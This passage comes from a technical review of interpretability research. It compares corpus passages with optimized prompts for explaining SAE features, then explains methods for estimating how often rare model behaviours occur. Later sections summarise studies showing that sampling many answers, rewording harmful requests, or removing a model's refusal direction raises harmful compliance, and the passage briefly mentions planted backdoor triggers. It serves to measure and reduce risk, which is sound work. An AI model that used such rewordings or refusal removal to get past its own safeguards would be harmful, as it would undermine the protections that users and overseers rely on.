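One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the SAE's features came from the kind of web text that the researchers searched, while the steering vectors came from texts chosen to express particular concepts. Web text may contain few passages that match those vectors well, in which case a corpus search would return weak matches that happen to share some other property. For example, the top corpus passage for a vector about removing safety precautions to be more helpful was about repentance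 and good deeds.

Repetitive examples also affect the two tests differently. A judge picking one concept out of ten needs only a clear example of it, so repetition does little harm in a multiple-choice test. Eight harbour timetables would be enough to choose "tides" over "medieval law", but a description based on them would miss the surfing forecasts, which would greatly reduce its recall.

The results for a natural-language autoencoder, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested, support this second explanation. When a judge used the autoencoder's text as the description of an SAE feature, it accepted only 7 percent of the activating passages, about as many as with a description of the wrong feature. When the autoencoder was applied to steering vectors for text concepts, a judge identified 92.8 percent of the concepts from its output. The autoencoder uses no corpus passages, so a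 lack of good matches in web text can't explain its results. The two tests differ in other ways too, including the judge, so this isn't conclusive.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the multiple-choice test on SAE features as well. If corpus passages still did worse than generated texts, the type of test would be the more likely explanation, whereas if they did better, the origin of the direction would be.

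### What people make of optimized prompts

Prompts from token searches often look like nonsense. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of whom was an author, whether they could see a feature's pattern in prompts from these searches. They used 60 features of Gemma 2 2B. Fifty came mostly from the harder end of their set, and the other ten were added because a prompt had activated them more strongly than any dataset example.

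For each feature, the raters saw an explanation the authors had written, the strongest dataset examples, and one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT, with the prompts in random order. A rating of 1 meant no visible pattern, a 3 meant the pattern made sense in context but wasn't clear from the prompt alone, and a 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the dataset examples.

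For GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to have clearer patterns. The correlation was 0.645, which is fairly strong but means that activation accounts for only about 42 percent of the variation in the ratings. Prompts with higher activations than the dataset examples were overwhelmingly easy to interpret, but the link was weaker among prompts with low activations. Adding ten features with very high activations may also have raised the correlation, since a wider range of values usually does.

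The fluency penalty did not significantly change GCG's ratings, but ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings. ADAPT has its own fluency penalty, but it also differs from GCG in several other ways, so the improvement may have little to do with fluency.

The raters already knew what each feature was supposed to detect, and a prompt full of words for magnets is easy to recognize when the explanation beside it mentions magnets. Someone who saw only the prompt, as a researcher would when a corpus search has found nothing, might do much worse. The scale is also biased toward agreement with the corpus, because a prompt that showed a real pattern missing from the dataset examples could get at most a 4. The raters agreed with one another moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

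High ratings and strong activations also do not prove that a synthesized input affects the model through the same internal steps as natural text.

### Two older comparisons

Researchers disagreed about the value of synthesized examples well before SAEs. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues argued that corpus examples can give a false picture of a neuron because they contain only combinations that people have written. One of their examples was a "race" neuron, but the evidence that it responds to motorcycle racing as well as horse racing is one misspelled word in a five-word string. Running the model on ordinary captions about motorcycle races would be a useful check.

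They found a similar problem with grammar. One part of their model predicted the next word of a caption, and another predicted what the picture looked like. For one neuron in the visual part, the corpus phrase with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. An optimized string of food words without "a" or "and" reached 64.46. Those two words were probably in the corpus phrase only because people use them in captions, though the phrase alone might suggest that the neuron needs a grammatical list.

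In the part of the model that predicted words, some optimized strings kept the grammar. For the neuron that predicts "umbrella", both the best corpus phrase and the optimized string ended in "under an". Synthesis helped here by showing which parts of the corpus examples were not needed to activate the neurons. The model was small and the strings had only five words, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

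Image research provides evidence on the other side. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) reports that people predicted what would activate units in an image network better from natural images than from optimized ones. This is also an older result, about optimized images that were often hard to recognize, and it doesn't tell us how well people would do with fluent text from a trained generator.

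### When matching text doesn't activate the feature

Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit its description. It doesn't measure how often the feature fires on text that fits, which Tian and colleagues call the feature's sensitivity. If a language model writes ten new passages about tides and the tide feature fires on six of them, its sensitivity is 60 percent.

They measured it without using descriptions, because a bad description could make a good feature look unreliable. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating excerpts and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. In early trials, they also included a description of the feature in the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate it. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general, so the result is further evidence that a description can lose information the examples contain.

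The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Someone who checked only the descriptions would think these features were well understood.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations. They showed human annotators 62 of these texts, mixed with real activating examples and texts for unrelated features, without saying which was which. The annotators rated 79 percent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real ones. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated. A text can therefore look to a person just like a feature's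 top-activating examples and still not activate the feature.

One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may not fire on a passage about algebra because the SAE has a narrower algebra feature that fires instead. The top examples for the mathematics feature don't show this gap, since they include only passages on which it fired. Larger dictionaries may have more such gaps. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million.

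A researcher who finds one strong input for a feature, by either method, should test variations on it before describing the feature. If "the neap tide turns at noon" activates the tide feature, the researcher can try changing the time, the kind of tide and the word order. Each variation takes one short run of the model. Variations that don't activate the feature are as useful as those that do, because they show what the description should exclude.

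These tests are especially important for rare features because the sensitivity results provide little evidence about them. Tian and colleagues excluded the rarest features, as well as any feature that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its own examples when those examples were shortened to about 21 tokens. These two rules excluded 79 percent of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The excluded features may be less sensitive than the rest, particularly those that depend on a long context, because a new text has to reproduce more of that context to activate them.

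## Estimating how often a synthesized case would occur naturally

A token search may find a short text that strongly activates a feature, and varying the text may show which words matter. The text proves that the feature can fire, but anyone deciding whether the feature matters in practice also needs to know how often it would fire on ordinary text.

The probability of the synthesized text is a poor guide to how often the case would occur naturally. At the Pile's average cross-entropy of about 3.7 nats per token, a typical 12-token passage has a probability of about e^(−3.7 × 12), or 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Almost any specific passage of that length is extremely improbable, including those that activate the most common features. A feature's firing rate is the total probability of all the texts that activate it, and the search has found only one of them.

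### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates this total by drawing texts from a distribution in which activating texts are common, then weighting each text to correct for the change. If a text x has natural probability p(x) and we draw it with probability q(x), its weight is p(x)/q(x). For example, a text that we draw a thousand times more often than it occurs naturally has a weight of 1/1000. To get the estimate, we add up the weights of the texts that activate the feature and divide by the total number of texts drawn.

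Suppose a feature fires only on "neap", "tide" and "table" in a row. To keep the numbers simple, let each of these tokens have a natural probability of 1/1,000 at its position, independently of the others. The phrase then has a probability of 10⁻⁹. We instead draw each of the three tokens with probability 1/2, so one sample in eight contains the whole phrase. Each success has the weight

(0.001 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹,

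and the estimate is, on average,

1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

With 700 samples, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion samples to be as precise.

The method works this well only if q covers all the common ways of activating the feature. Suppose the feature also fires on "ebb flow chart", which has a natural probability of 10⁻⁷, but our search didn't find it. If q divides the remaining half of the probability at each position among the other tokens in their natural proportions, "ebb flow chart" will appear about once in 80 million samples. Our 700 samples will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will be near 10⁻⁹, about a hundred times too low.

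The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare run that includes "ebb flow chart" gives it a weight of about 8 and produces a huge overestimate. But in a typical run, every success has the same weight, so the result looks precise. An estimate built around synthesized examples is therefore best treated as a likely lower bound, unless there is another reason to think the search found every common kind of activating text.

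### An experiment with rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a chosen token would score highest among all possible next tokens. The models always output their top-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

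The researchers used eight input distributions. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another produced random English words, and a third produced jumbled pieces of Python code ending in a colon. For every distribution, they drew each token independently of the others. The text was mostly nonsense, but its probability was easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

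For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the lowest "true" values are uncertain by about half.

Each estimation method had a budget equal to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many random inputs, the chance of seeing a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ at least once is 0.7 percent.

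### Two methods that find examples

Both importance-sampling methods use gradients to decide which tokens to draw more often, much as GCG uses them to choose swaps. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling treats each position separately. It averages the gradient of the target's score over many inputs to estimate how much each token at each position helps. If a token has an average contribution s, its new probability is

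q(token) ∝ p(token) × e^(s/T),

where the temperature T controls how far the new distribution moves from the original. If "neap" has a natural probability of 1/1,000 and s/T = 6.9, while the other tokens have s = 0, the formula multiplies its share by about 1,000 and raises its probability to 1/2, as in our example.

This works badly when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs the target when the last two tokens are identical. No token helps on its own, so gradients averaged over many inputs barely favor one token over another.

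Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles such cases by scoring the whole input. It aims to draw each input x with a probability proportional to p(x) × e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score. It can't calculate these probabilities directly, because that would require adding up the values for all possible inputs. It instead takes a random walk, changing one token at a time:

1. It picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a new token.
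2. It compares the value of p(x) × e^(M(x)/T) before and after the change.
3. It accepts or rejects the change at random, with better changes more likely to be accepted.

For example, suppose T = 1 and a swap raises the target's score by 2, but the new token is a tenth as probable as the old one. The value changes by a factor of e² × 0.1 = 0.74. If the reverse swap is equally likely to be proposed, the walk accepts the change 74 percent of the time. The walk can leave a local optimum where GCG would stop, because it sometimes accepts a worse input.

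### Two methods that extrapolate

The other two methods don't need an example of the rare event. They run the model on random inputs, record its activations or scores, and estimate how often more extreme values would occur. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation.

Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input, then fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.4, a gap of zero is five standard deviations from the average, and the curve gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of reaching it. The target's score can equal the highest score but never exceed it, so the bell curve can't be exactly right near zero, where the estimate depends on it.

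Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each final activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and recombines them. In a toy version, each part is a single number, and the model outputs the target when the two numbers sum to at least 13.

| Input | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 |
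| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |

None of the four inputs reaches 13, but the first part of A and the second part of B add up to 14. This is the only one of the 16 possible combinations that reaches 13, so the estimated probability is 1/16. With 65,536 inputs there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, which the method can count without checking each one.

The estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated numbers may still depend on each other. For example, it is too high if no real text can combine the first part of A with the second part of B.

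### Which method did best

Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Of the two, the method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Performance also varied considerably between the eight input distributions.

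The ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. An estimate r times the true probability gets a penalty of r − ln r − 1, so the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too high and 1.4 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities.

This adjustment can correct a method whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. A researcher with one new feature has no known firing rates to fit the curve to, so the unadjusted estimate could be further off than the experiment suggests.

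Despite these results, Wu and Hilton are more interested in extrapolation. The post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* from the Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, explains that importance sampling fails if the search can't find any input that causes the event. The post's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 unpredictable-looking bits. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but we can estimate the output's probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

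They also want to use training to make dangerous behaviour less likely. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the behaviour and training on them. An extrapolated estimate might let developers reduce the risk without finding such an input.

Extrapolation doesn't require finding an activating input, but it assumes that rare activations follow the pattern of common ones. It would therefore probably also fail on a planted trigger such as "SEP code 864".

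### Applying the methods to features

With a small change, the search methods could estimate how often a feature fires. They would look for inputs that raise the feature's value before the threshold is applied, instead of a token's score, and count a success whenever that value exceeded the threshold. Like token search, they would still need to give partial credit to inputs that come close.

The researcher also has to define what counts as one event. A feature might fire on one token in a million but in one 64-token window in 100,000, so an estimate for windows can't be compared with an activation density measured over tokens.

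Gaussian Logit Difference could also be adapted by fitting a bell curve to the feature's value before the threshold is applied. Quadratic Logit Decomposition would need more thought. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then chooses the direction in which the smallest change produces the target output. The rest of the activation still matters because an output token's logit has to be higher than every other token's.

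But many SAE features depend on one dot product and a threshold. The shortest route to activating such a feature runs entirely along the direction that determines the dot product, so the second part would contribute the same amount for every input. Recombining the parts would then only reproduce the values already observed. Applying the idea to such a feature would require a different split, perhaps at an earlier layer, and new experiments to test it.

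### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton varied the input and kept the model's behaviour deterministic. Several later studies instead keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling produces an unusual answer.

These methods could help a researcher estimate how often a feature fires while a model writes answers to a single prompt. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, and the model computes the exact probability of each one, so the researcher would not have to guess the probability of the text.

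Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

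To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they steered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. For a long answer, this weight is a product over many tokens and can become extreme. To limit this, they mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token, and let the steered model write only the beginning of the answer. If the steered model writes ten tokens and the original model writes the rest, only those ten affect the weight.

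With these changes, the estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is less certain for the rarest behaviour, because at a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 answers contain only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers, which makes the remaining brute-force rates too high on average.

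The wording of a request also greatly affected the estimate. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28 percent probability for the worst of 25 rewordings. An estimate for one synthesized prompt may therefore differ greatly from estimates for other prompts with the same meaning.

Dorman and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and varied the model's output. They used an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories and estimated how often it would continue one story opening with text suited to much older readers. Each step of their random walk cuts the current continuation at a random point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards a higher reading age. They ran the walk at several bias strengths and combined the samples using weights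 that removed the bias.

With about 400 million tokens for each method, the biased walk measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. But doubling the length of the walk changed some estimates for the most extreme texts by nearly 100%, so these are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude. Dorman and colleagues note that when a property is almost always zero, the walk needs a smoother substitute to guide it. For an SAE feature, its value before the threshold is applied is an obvious candidate.

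A third method, from Pernice and Aranguri in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also varies only the model's output. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its refusal direction removed, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. If a half-and-half blend complies 10 percent of the time, and a blend with 70 percent of the original complies 1 percent of the time, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.03 percent for the original.

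They focused on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method distinguished requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also beat importance sampling, though the version they tested lacked the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used. The test measured how well the method ranked the requests, so the predicted rates could be less accurate. The straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

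### The probability of natural text

There is no formula for p(x) when x is text that people write. The Alignment Research Center suggests using the output of a generative model as the input distribution. A language model's probabilities could substitute for p(x), but the estimate would be how often the feature fires on that model's text rather than on text that people write.

Small errors in these probabilities multiply. A language model that overestimates each token's probability by 10 percent overestimates the probability of a 64-token text by a factor of 1.1⁶⁴, or about 450. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a model may be consistently wrong about kinds of text it rarely saw in training, such as Manx or error logs, and these may be the texts that activate a rare feature.

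A language model can also assign high probability to text that nobody would write. When Dorman and colleagues pushed their model towards a high reading age, it produced a story about a character called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The model assigned fairly high probability to such repetitive text. An optimizer searching for probable text that activates a feature could find similar strings, which would make the estimated firing rate too high.

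Calculating the weights also requires the probability of producing each string under the distribution q. GCG and EPO don't provide this probability, so their strings can't be weighted. A trained generator does provide it, because it is a language model. Its texts could serve as samples, each weighted by the ordinary model's probability divided by the generator's.

Those weights could vary enormously. If two 64-token texts differ by 0.2 per token in the logarithm of this ratio, one gets about 360,000 times the weight of the other, so a single text could determine nearly the whole estimate. One remedy is to take 90 percent of the texts from the generator and 10 percent from the ordinary language model, and to calculate q for the mixture. No text can then have a weight above 10, but activating text that the generator never writes will appear only a tenth as often as in ordinary samples.

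When synthesis has identified a specific phrase, it may be simpler to count how often that phrase appears in a large text collection. A program can search for "neap tide table" in far more text than a language model could process with the same amount of compute. If the phrase reliably activates the feature in different contexts, its frequency is an approximate lower bound on the feature's firing rate in that collection.

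### Estimating without running any inputs

The Alignment Research Center has since worked on methods that run no inputs through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. The inputs vary and the network is deterministic, as in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

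Suppose, for example, that 100 units each receive an independent input from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, so its output has a variance of 0.34. A feature adds half of the outputs with a weight of 0.1 and the other half with a weight of −0.1, so its mean is 0, its variance is 100 × 0.1² × 0.34 = 0.34, and its standard deviation is 0.58. If the feature fires above 3, its threshold is 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve gives a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ that it fires.

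The sum has slightly heavier tails than a bell curve, and correcting for them raises the estimate to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. A small departure from the bell curve can therefore greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues track such departures with cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and whose later terms describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

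They tested this on random networks with layers of 256 units, in which the final units fired only above 3. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its error was below 30 percent for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than one in 5,695, and the method remained better than the alternatives down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In separate tests of average outputs, the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The current software is also often slower than sampling, even though it needs fewer arithmetic operations.

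A unit that fires above a threshold is closer to an SAE feature than an output token is, but the setting is otherwise much simpler than a language model because the weights are random and the inputs follow a known bell curve. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make specific, more complicated departures from the bell curve matter, and the method can't yet identify which ones to track.

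*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines the Alignment Research Center's longer-term plan, which is to watch for structure as a network learns it and use that structure to guide the estimate. The plan also requires a description of the input distribution. Natural text is known only through examples, and Wu and colleagues list such inputs among the open problems.
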